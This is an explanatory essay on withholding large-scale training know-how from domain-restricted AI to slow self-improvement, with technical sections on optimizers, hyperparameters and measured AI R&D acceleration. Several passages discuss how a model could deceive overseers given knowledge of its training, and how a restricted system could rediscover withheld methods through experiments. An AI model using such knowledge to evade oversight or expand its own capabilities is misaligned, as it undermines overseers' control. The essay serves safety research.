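# Withholding large-scale training know-how from domain-restricted AI

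## Training know-how and the idea of withholding it

The builders of a domain-restricted AI system deliberately limit its knowledge to chosen subjects. It might cover mathematics, physics and chemistry but contain almost nothing about politics or psychology. The builders hope that the system cannot easily misuse knowledge it lacks. Machine learning, the discipline that produces such systems, is hard to leave out because most of its theory is ordinary statistics, optimization and linear algebra, which a system for science needs. Builders could include the theory and withhold only training know-how, the practical knowledge of how to train large neural networks, which people have learned mainly from experiments.

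### How engineers train a large network

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is a search for values of those numbers that make the formula's output useful. A network with a single parameter is enough to show how the search works.

Suppose a model uses the formula prediction = w × x and has one training example, in which the input x = 2 should give the output 10. If w starts at 3, the prediction is 6, which is off by 4. The loss measures how bad a prediction is. In this example it is the squared error, 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as w rises. Calculus gives 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so a larger w will lower the loss. A gradient step moves w against the slope, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new w is 3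 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The prediction rises to 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. More steps bring w closer to 5, where the loss is zero.

At a learning rate of 0.3, the step moves w from 3 to 7.8, the prediction jumps to 15.6, and the loss rises to 31.36. Every further step increases the loss. In this toy case, a student can work out on paper that the loss shrinks toward zero at any rate below 0.25 and grows at any rate above it. Nobody has such a calculation for a network with hundreds of billions of parameters, where the behavior of the slopes keeps changing during training. The people who train such networks find good learning rates largely by trying them out, usually on smaller models first.

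A language model is trained the same way. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The computer averages the loss over a large batch of tokens and uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient for every parameter at once. A rule called the optimizer then turns the gradients into changes to the parameters, and the process repeats with the next batch. The toy example used the simplest optimizer, while those in common use also keep running averages of past gradients. The settings that engineers choose before training, such as learning rate and batch size, are called hyperparameters.

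Training takes compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. At the largest sizes, trying out settings one after another would take too much compute, so knowing beforehand which ones will work is very valuable.

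*Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* (2023), an essay on limiting what language models know, describes the two usual stages of training. Pretraining runs the loop above over a huge corpus, mostly internet text, and gives the model knowledge. Post-training is much shorter and shapes skills and behaviour, for instance by rewarding the kind of answer that human raters prefer. The essay argues from the evidence that post-training acts like a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining and seldom erases any of it. If so, anyone who wants a model to lack certain knowledge has good reason to start with the pretraining data.

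### Systems without human models

The case for restricting AI systems by subject began with human beings rather than training know-how. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged their colleagues to put more work into AI that does not use "human models", meaning learned models of what people want or approve of and of how they think.

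Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that inspecting an AI system's work reveals more about its quality when the system has no model of human judgement. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design. If the system has no such model, a design that looks good to them is fairly strong evidence of a good design. If it has learned what inspectors approve of, it may have produced a design suited to passing inspection, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second kind of system to a student who studies past exams instead of the material.

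They also worry that a bug would be more dangerous in a system with a detailed model of human preferences than in one working on an abstract puzzle. In their toy example, a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, and a system meant to satisfy those preferences works against them. A good psychological model of people also makes manipulating them much easier. They give some weight to two stranger possibilities: that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself deserve moral concern, and that predicting agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system. They think human modelling makes the second only slightly more likely.

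*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes the idea as one of its designs and calls it "STEM AI". The builders train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They then use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a network, to make sure that the model is not thinking about anything else. Hubinger hoped that the system would be powerful at technical problems but far less able to trick its overseers, because it would have no complex model of human behaviour.

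Kumar and Garrabrant raise an objection to their own position, which is that such a system may not be very useful. Even if it mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it would have no information about what people value, so it is unclear how anyone would use it to bring about a better future. Someone would also have to specify each useful task without referring to people. Hubinger concedes that confining a system to technical problems could massively limit its usefulness, but he argues that solving some purely technical problems would be enormously valuable. He gives protein folding and nanotechnology as examples, and thinks the economic gains from such work, including cures for major illnesses, could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI.

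That reply seems good enough for a builder who wants medicines and materials, but it doesn't help one who wants the first advanced system to help make the second one safe. According to Hubinger, STEM AI is the only one of the eleven designs that cannot do this work, because its safety comes from never thinking about humans.

### Why machine learning is the awkward subject

Nothing in the argument so far would exclude machine learning from a technical curriculum, since the subject is not about human beings. But two of the weaknesses Hubinger finds in STEM AI involve machine learning. First, a model that considers only technical problems could still create other models, which might consider anything. Second, the technology a STEM AI produces could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be safe.

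Both are forms of self-improvement in the broad sense that an AI system helps make itself or its successors more capable, with or without people in between. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a research system of AI agents, human staff, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and need not involve one AI rewriting itself. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), weak loops of this sort are arguably at work already. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi reports that the evaluation group METR put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3.

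According to *Self-Improving AI* (2025), automatic improvement until recently meant finding better weights, while the architecture, data, objective, update rule and code stayed mostly fixed, but the search now extends to those as well. Much of what people know about making those choices well at large scale is training know-how, so a system without it would probably contribute less to a self-improvement loop, though how much less is hard to say. *From AGI to ASI* describes the dynamics of self-improvement as poorly understood and says the process may fizzle out because good feedback and evaluation cannot keep up.

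There is a reason to keep machine learning out, but doing so is difficult. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a set of design rules for a limited AI that comes from a work of fiction, recommends that builders list the subjects a system is allowed rather than those it is forbidden, and that the system figure out only what its task requires. A list of number theory, mechanics and thermodynamics excludes virology well enough, but it includes most of the theory of machine learning, because that theory uses mathematics the system needs to be any good at physics. The gradient step above is first-year calculus, and a chemist looking for the lowest-energy shape of a molecule can take the same step. The loss of a language model is an average negative log-likelihood, which statisticians were minimizing long before language models existed. The layers of a network are largely matrix multiplications.

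The nearest published proposal would remove the whole subject from the training data. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (Beren, 2023) proposes deleting machine-learning papers and the main online forums on AI safety from the pretraining corpus. Beren's concern is deception rather than self-improvement. To fool its overseers, a model needs to know that it is in training, how gradient descent works, roughly what its own architecture is, and how people might catch it. In the discussion under the forum copy of the essay, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a reader objected that filtering out whole sites was too crude. Beren agreed that this was the broadest and crudest version that would work, and that a more targeted one was possible.

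Beren's concern is deception, which calls for removing even the basic account of gradient descent. Guarding against self-improvement allows a narrower cut that leaves in the textbook material and removes only the hard-won practical knowledge. Beren expects that removing the safety forums would hardly hurt a model's general ability, but is less sure about removing machine-learning papers, which might be valuable training data. The narrower cut would presumably reduce that ability less.

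### Where the line would run

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out proposal for the narrower restriction, which would keep the theory but withhold the know-how in order to slow self-improvement. Parts of the idea exist, though. For example, a reader of *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* suggested adding the ability to self-improve to the list of things that builders might remove from a model.

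In practice Anthropic has come closest. According to *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of milestones in AI, the company "deliberately limited" two abilities while training its November 2026 model: writing faster low-level code for AI chips, and improving the architecture of language models. It held both at about the level of an earlier model. Zvi adds that METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Still, this was a general-purpose model, and the company put a ceiling on abilities; it did not take out a body of knowledge. (In June it had tried limiting the model's help with requests on such topics as pretraining pipelines, in a passage that Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes.)

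The proposed distinction is between training know-how and shared mathematics, meaning the statistics, optimization, linear algebra and general computing that machine learning has in common with other fields. Gradient descent clearly belongs to shared mathematics, and so does the reasoning behind the 0.25 limit in the toy example. Maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, also belongs there. An astronomer can use it to fit an orbit.

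When training a very large language model, engineers commonly raise the learning rate over the early steps and lower it later. Theory explains why too high a rate ruins training, but the numbers that suit a particular size of model come mostly from training runs. Similarly, no statistics textbook covers how much program code to mix with the web text in a pretraining corpus, or how strictly to filter both. People learned this by training models on different mixtures and comparing them, and they never wrote down some of what they learned.

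An exchange in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025) draws a similar contrast. When the interviewer remarked that neural networks are just equations, too, the physicist Miles Cranmer answered that a new physical theory must still satisfy all previous observations, whereas in machine learning "you start from scratch every time you train a model". Cranmer was talking about what models retain, not what their makers know. But his remark helps explain why so much of the makers' knowledge takes the form of experience, since reading the equations isn't enough to predict how the next training run will go.

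Some cases are hard to classify as either domain knowledge or training know-how. SciTechDaily describes a team of cosmologists who first trained a neural network on simulations of the standard model of the universe, then carried it over to more complex models that include possible new physics. The first step is called pretraining, and its purpose was to reduce the number of simulations that take a lot of computing. Knowing when this shortcut is worthwhile would stay in the system if knowledge were sorted by purpose, because the cosmologists use it to study the universe and a system built to help them would be worse without it. It would be withheld if knowledge were sorted by origin, because they learned it by training networks, and companies apply the same lesson at a much larger scale to build language models.

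Even a clean line between permitted and withheld knowledge has limits as a barrier. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) notes that removing information cannot prevent an AI from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose or rediscovering what is missing. Both problems apply to training know-how. An AI permitted to know about gradient descent could apply it to large-scale training. The essay counts virology among the subjects that an AI would find very hard to work out again from scratch. Training know-how is similar in that an AI could not work out all of it by thinking alone, but the experiments need only a computer, which an AI system may well have access to.

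Anyone drawing this line, or judging one that someone else drew, therefore has to answer two questions and settle a test for each in advance. The first is whether the line is principled, meaning that the stated reason for it sorts new cases consistently, including the cosmologists' shortcut. The second is whether it is meaningful, meaning that a system on the restricted side improves itself more slowly, or at greater cost, by an amount that matters. A line can be principled without being meaningful. For example, a rule that withheld only advice on learning rates would be easy to apply, but a capable system might need no more than a few extra trial runs to make up for the missing advice.

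## Deciding what the restriction must achieve

Withholding knowledge from a system may not slow self-improvement if the system can fill the gap by running experiments, or if it works with experienced engineers who can fill it. Before deciding which techniques to withhold, the builders therefore need to decide how people will use the system and how large a slowdown would count as meaningful.

### Four situations

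In the most confined situation, the system only answers questions. It cannot train anything or test its guesses, so it mostly cannot acquire the know-how it lacks. The restriction prevents leakage, so someone who asks how to train a large model gets general mathematics back. But it doesn't stop the system from reasoning about know-how that the user supplies. An engineer can paste in the log of a failing training run, and a system that is good at optimization theory may well find the fault.

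If the system can also run code on an ordinary machine, missing know-how slows it down rather than stopping it, because it can train small networks, compare settings and keep whichever works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an unrestricted model did something similar when it made code for training a small network run about 52 times faster. Missing know-how still matters where small experiments mislead. Some faults appear only in networks too big for one machine, and some techniques help only at large sizes. A system confined to small runs would see neither, and might not know to look for them.

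A large computing cluster removes most of that protection. The system can repeat the experiments that taught human engineers, at the same sizes, so withholding the know-how only delays it. The system wastes training runs rediscovering what it lacks, which leaves less compute for training a successor. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as incremental: people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A capable system with a cluster could do the same. Anthropic also expects that, if AI systems come to build their successors unaided, the pace will depend on the supply of compute and how quickly efficiencies are found. Anything that increases the compute needed would then slow the process directly, at least until the system has relearned the missing know-how.

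Finally, people may carry out the system's advice. At an AI company, those people already know how to train large models and would supply the learning rates and data mixtures themselves. The system would contribute mathematics, code and analysis of results, which the restriction does not remove. Without training know-how, it would be worse at using earlier experiments to propose the next one and at noticing an engineer's mistake, but it would still be useful. The restriction is much more effective if the people lack the know-how too.

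The usual arrangement today seems to be an expert working with AI assistance. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control and gain much of their speed by using models as research assistants. But a system may not stay in one situation. A question-answering model needs only a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools, to run code. It therefore seems safer to judge a restriction by the most permissive situation the system is likely to meet.

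### Four questions to ask of every item

Each piece of know-how then faces the same four questions:

1. Does it follow from shared mathematics or general computing?
2. Does an allowed field need it?
3. How much extra compute does its absence cost?
4. How cheaply can experiments find it again?

Withholding an item that follows from shared mathematics achieves little, because a system good enough to be useful in physics can derive it. The upper limit on the learning rate in the one-parameter example is one such item. If an allowed field needs the item, as cosmology needs the pretraining shortcut, withholding it makes the system worse at its intended work.

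These two questions test whether the line is principled, and their answers are the same wherever the system runs. The system's situation matters much more for the questions about compute and experiments, which test whether the line is meaningful. For example, a chemist doesn't need to know what proportion of a pretraining corpus should be program code. Withholding that figure would hinder a system trying to train a large model, though how much would have to be measured. A system with a compute cluster could find a decent proportion by training a series of smaller models on different mixtures, but one that only answers questions would have to guess.

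### Putting a number on missing know-how

The usual unit for the third question is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match a technique's benefit. Suppose engineers need 10²³ operations to train a model with some technique, and 3 × 10²³ to train an equally good model without it. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is 3.

Suppose that a restriction withholds three techniques, with invented gains of 1.5, 2 and 3. If the gains multiply, a system without any of the three needs 1.5 × 2 × 3 = 9 times the compute for the same result. If progress across the field cuts the compute needed for a given result sixfold each year, a factor of 9 is equivalent to t years of that progress, where 6ᵗ = 9. That gives t = ln 9 / ln 6, or about 1.2 years.

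Gains often don't multiply, because techniques overlap. If the technique worth 1.5 only fixes a problem that the technique worth 2 also fixes, having both is no better than having the stronger one. The three together are then worth 6 rather than 9, and the setback from withholding them falls to exactly one year of progress. Techniques can also depend on each other. One that allows a much higher learning rate may be useless without another that keeps training stable at that rate.

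Sorting know-how item by item can mislead builders when techniques overlap. The standard way to measure a technique's effect is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient from a full recipe. If two techniques do the same job, removing either one barely increases the compute needed, because the other still does that job. A builder could conclude from two separate ablations that neither technique matters and leave both in the training data, even though removing both from the recipe would have doubled the compute needed. Builders should therefore measure related techniques by removing them together.

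The compute-equivalent gain is also only an upper limit on the damage, because a system can use compute to rediscover what was withheld. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁴ operations and lacks a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Doing without it takes another 10²⁴ operations. But if 50 trial runs of 10²¹ operations each are enough to rediscover the technique, the search takes 5 × 10²² operations, or 5% of the planned run. The restriction then adds that 5% once and nothing to later runs. The third and fourth questions therefore have to go together, because an item is worth withholding only if doing without it and rediscovering it both take a lot of compute.

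The "1.2 years" figure expresses a ninefold increase in compute as years of work by an entire industry, so for the same reason it doesn't forecast how long one system would be delayed. A developer with nine times the compute to spare would lose no time. On a fixed cluster, a 30-day training run would take 270 days. A system with no computer might never recover the techniques, but one that searches well might recover them in weeks, especially since it may have strong hints that they exist, which the field did not have.

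### Where efficiency gains come from

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper uses a statistical method that puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same ones.

Older estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are lower. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier finding that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which works out at roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the invented ninefold cost would equal 2.4 years of progress instead of 1.2. When they looked for the sources of the gain, ablations on small models accounted for less than a factor of ten and other innovations described in the literature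 for less than another ten, which left most of it unexplained.

Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating that trend, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale.

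A technique that helps little in a small experiment may help a great deal in a large one, so a builder cannot rely on small-scale evidence to judge it safe to include. A system with only one machine may overlook the technique for the same reason. But if one famous and fully published design supplied most of the historical gain, withholding the lesser tricks around it would deprive the system of much less than the headline figure suggests.

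More recent evidence points to post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most to recent growth in model capabilities, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives some of Kaplan's comparisons. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and then 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 differed by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. Kaplan attributes these gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for results such as working code.

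So the compute-equivalent gain of a technique depends on how performance is measured. A better recipe for reinforcement learning produces no gain in pretraining loss, but it may improve what the finished model can do more than anything else on the list. A restriction that covered only pretraining would leave that recipe unrestricted.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* traces new abilities to falling loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity when it fell below 0.8. The loss fell much faster in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits most of that to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part to automation. Both accounts may be right about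 different years. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again.

A single family of techniques can change the pace of the whole field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which owe much to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of capability.

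### The acceleration at Anthropic

All this would matter less if AI systems contributed little to AI research. The most detailed outside study of that contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past records of algorithmic efficiency, compute figures and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

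METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It means that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and everything else it saw, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

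METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These figures give a rough upper limit on what any restriction could achieve in that case. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, removing AI from the research would bring the pace down to about 1.2 times the old one. Withholding only training know-how would achieve only part of that reduction, since the models would still write code and do mathematics.

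Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a prototype index of automation, which uses internal records to sort work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated in over 90% of the work and acted with full autonomy in none of it. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to grade AI-generated work is a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

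When AI speeds up a large share of research work, the whole process speeds up by less. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. If withholding know-how returned some of that work to human speed, so that AI accelerated only 50% of the total, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. A restriction can therefore slow research meaningfully while leaving most of the work unaffected, as long as the part it affects has no quick substitute.

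Staff estimates of the speed-up are much higher than METR's figure but are much weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR gave the polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual speed differs from company speed. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the size and framing of a staff survey. Code counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. According to a note METR (2026) published in July, the increase could mean that coding has become cheaper by a factor of at least 23 while extra code adds little, or that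 coding has become only somewhat cheaper while extra code is worth a lot.

Outsiders can check little of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". McCandlish also called the material commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only motive. Still, a leading developer evidently believes that knowing what works would help a competent rival a good deal, which is the premise of withholding know-how from an AI system. Zvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who said that gains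 in compute efficiency appear to be a very large component of the acceleration.

METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. But further automation of research could be speeding up progress more than METR estimated. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because it has changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

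Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, so the argument bears on METR's result only indirectly. Three months before the assessment, Lewis (2026) raised a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. If so, "twice as fast" partly reflects how the index spaces its points. Builders therefore have good reason to set their own bar in compute and number of experiments, which come in equal units, rather than in index points.

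## Sorting optimizers and hyperparameter settings

A system for physics or chemistry has to know numerical optimization, so knowledge about optimizers is worth withholding only if the system could not easily work it out from what it already knows.

### What numerical optimization supplies

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss in one dimension is roughly the parabola ½a(x − x\*)², where x\* is the best value and a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope at x is a(x − x\*), so a gradient step with learning rate η moves x to x − ηa(x − x\*), which multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/a. The loss in the first section's toy example, (2w − 10)², has a curvature of 8, which is why its learning rate limit is 0.25.

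With many parameters, the curvature differs by direction, and the most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1, where the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error by −0.8 in the steep direction and by 0.91 in the flat one, so both errors shrink. At 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. After ten steps, the error in the flat direction has fallen to about a third, but the error in the steep direction has grown sixfold and the run is diverging.

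The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which makes progress along the flat one slow. Momentum, which dates from 1964, eases the problem. The optimizer keeps a running sum of gradients, v ← βv + g, and moves the parameters by −ηv. Gradients that keep pointing the same way add up, while those that flip sign largely cancel. Momentum also raises the limit on the learning rate from 2/a to (2 + 2β)/a. With β = 0.9 and a curvature of 20, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

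### Where deep networks depart from the textbook

Cohen and colleagues then measured the largest curvature while training real networks, computing each gradient from the whole training set. One was a small network learning to classify 5,000 images at a learning rate of 0.01. On the parabola, training at that rate becomes unstable once the curvature passes 2/0.01 = 200. The network's curvature rose steadily to 200, and the parameters then began to oscillate with growing amplitude, as predicted. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but the run did not diverge. The loss kept falling, unevenly, while the curvature hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it across a range of networks and learning rates.

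The limit is hard to use for choosing a learning rate because the curvature depends on the rate the engineer has already chosen. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image classifier with extremely small steps, the largest curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. An engineer who measured it at the start would have thought any rate below 0.32 safe, but staying below the limit throughout would have required a rate under 0.0009. Staying below the limit also slows training. In one comparison, a rate low enough to do so took 3,700 steps, while a higher one took 1,000. Cohen and colleagues said they did not know why the curvature keeps rising.

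Theorists have since explained parts of this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function that behaves the same way and proved why it ends up close to the limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) predicts the average path of an optimizer through the oscillations, but the calculation is practical only for small networks trained on small datasets.

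Evidence from language models is recent. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested models of up to 787 million parameters. At most points in training, they found that training on a parabola fitted to the loss would be stable at the actual learning rate but diverge at a slightly higher one. The effect disappeared when the learning rate or the batch became small enough. They also found that the loss always curves downward in some directions, where the parabola predicts divergence at any learning rate. They note that there is still no unified explanation. The theory now describes much of what happens during a run, but an engineer still can't use it to pick the learning rate for a new model.

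### Adam and AdamW, term by term

Most language models have learned through AdamW, an extension of the optimizer Adam. For each parameter w with gradient g, it keeps two running averages and then takes a step:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

The first average, m, is momentum in a slightly different form. With β₁ = 0.9, it covers roughly the last ten gradients. The second, v, is an average of the squared gradient, and with β₂ = 0.95 it covers about the last twenty steps. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up during the first steps. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

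Dividing by √v gives every parameter a step of similar size. Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 100 and another a steady gradient of 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second. Under Adam, m/√v is close to 1 for both, so both move by about η. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while √v does not, and the parameter barely moves.

The last term, ηλw, is weight decay, the W in AdamW. It pulls each parameter toward zero. With η = 0.0008 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.008% of the parameter's value, so a parameter that received no gradient would halve in about 8,700 steps.

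A statistician would recognize every piece of this, from the moving averages to the division by a typical size and the shrinkage toward zero. It is less clear why the combination suits neural networks so well. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) shows that Adam has its own stability limit on the curvature after its rescaling, equal to 38/η when β₁ is 0.9. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests this higher limit as one possible reason Adam is so forgiving.

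### Settings that people derive and settings they find by trial

The rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size comes closest to being derived mathematically. Averaging over B independent examples divides the variance of the gradient by B, so the variance of a parameter update is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate. Keeping that variance constant requires the learning rate to grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, used this rule at NVIDIA on models of up to 72 billion parameters. They call it a heuristic, since the algebra doesn't require the variance to stay constant, but consider it safer for large jumps in batch size than a rival rule that raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Neither rule gives the size beyond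 which a larger batch stops helping, so people have to measure it.

Theory explains the purpose of three other settings but leaves their values open. Warmup, the gradual rise of the learning rate at the start, helps because the shape of the loss changes quickly early on and Adam's averages are based on few gradients. Lowering the learning rate later helps because noisy gradients keep the parameters moving around a minimum, and smaller steps let them settle. Weight decay is closely related to ridge regression, which statisticians use to stop a model from fitting noise. These explanations don't determine how long the warmup should last or what shape the learning rate's decay should have. Khona and colleagues raise the rate linearly, hold it constant for most of the run, then lower it along a square-root curve to 1% of its peak.

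People choose β₁, β₂, ε and the clipping threshold almost entirely by trial or habit. Clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds the threshold, and it's easy to see why this is done without knowing what threshold to use. Khona and colleagues left ε at 10⁻⁸ without tuning it, and say that someone still has to work out how it should change with model size.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) describe such trials in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Starting from a published recipe, they tried a list of values for one setting while holding the rest fixed, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. In their AdamW example, doubling the warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps took the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size took it to 3.263. Raising the clipping cap from 1 to 2 made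 no visible difference.

Wen and colleagues found that many settings hardly matter near their best values, and that most of the others have the same best value at every model and dataset size they tried. For AdamW, only the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size needed new values as models or datasets grew. They fitted a formula to the best values from 12 smaller combinations of model and dataset size, and used it to predict settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The loss with the predicted settings was within 0.003 of the best loss found by a full search.

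A system with some compute could do the same. Their smallest model had 130 million parameters and, in the basic setting, trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, using about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A hundred such runs would use 0.02% of the compute in a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Even a hundred of the largest runs behind the formula, with 520 million parameters and eight times as much data per parameter, would use about 2.6%.

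### A tuning problem that became a calculation

The best learning rate also used to depend on a network's width, the number of units in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), widening a simple image classifier from 256 units to 8,192 shifted the best rate by about a factor of ten. Engineers guessed the settings of large models from those of small ones, with mixed results.

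The cause is visible in a tiny network that multiplies its input x by n numbers, u₁ to uₙ, multiplies each result by a second number, v₁ to vₙ, and adds everything up. In the usual setup, the u's start at a size of about 1 and the v's at about 1/√n, which keeps the initial output at a reasonable size for any width n. A gradient step adds a multiple θ of each u to the matching v. This changes the output by θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x, or about θnx. A step with the same θ therefore changes the output about 32 times as much at a width of 8,192 as at 256. Dividing the learning rate of the v's by n cancels this growth.

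Maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this reasoning to every kind of weight in a network. Suppose an engineer using Adam finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, and the target model is 32 times as wide, at 8,192. Under μP, the input weights and biases keep the 0.004 rate, while the hidden and output weights get 0.004/32 = 0.000125. The output weights also start smaller than usual, with their initial variance divided by 32² instead of 32. The attention layers need a different scaling factor too.

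Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied its hyperparameter settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% of the compute used for pretraining. Their theory covers changes in width, but only experiments show that settings carry over when depth, batch size or training length changes. The best weight decay does not carry over.

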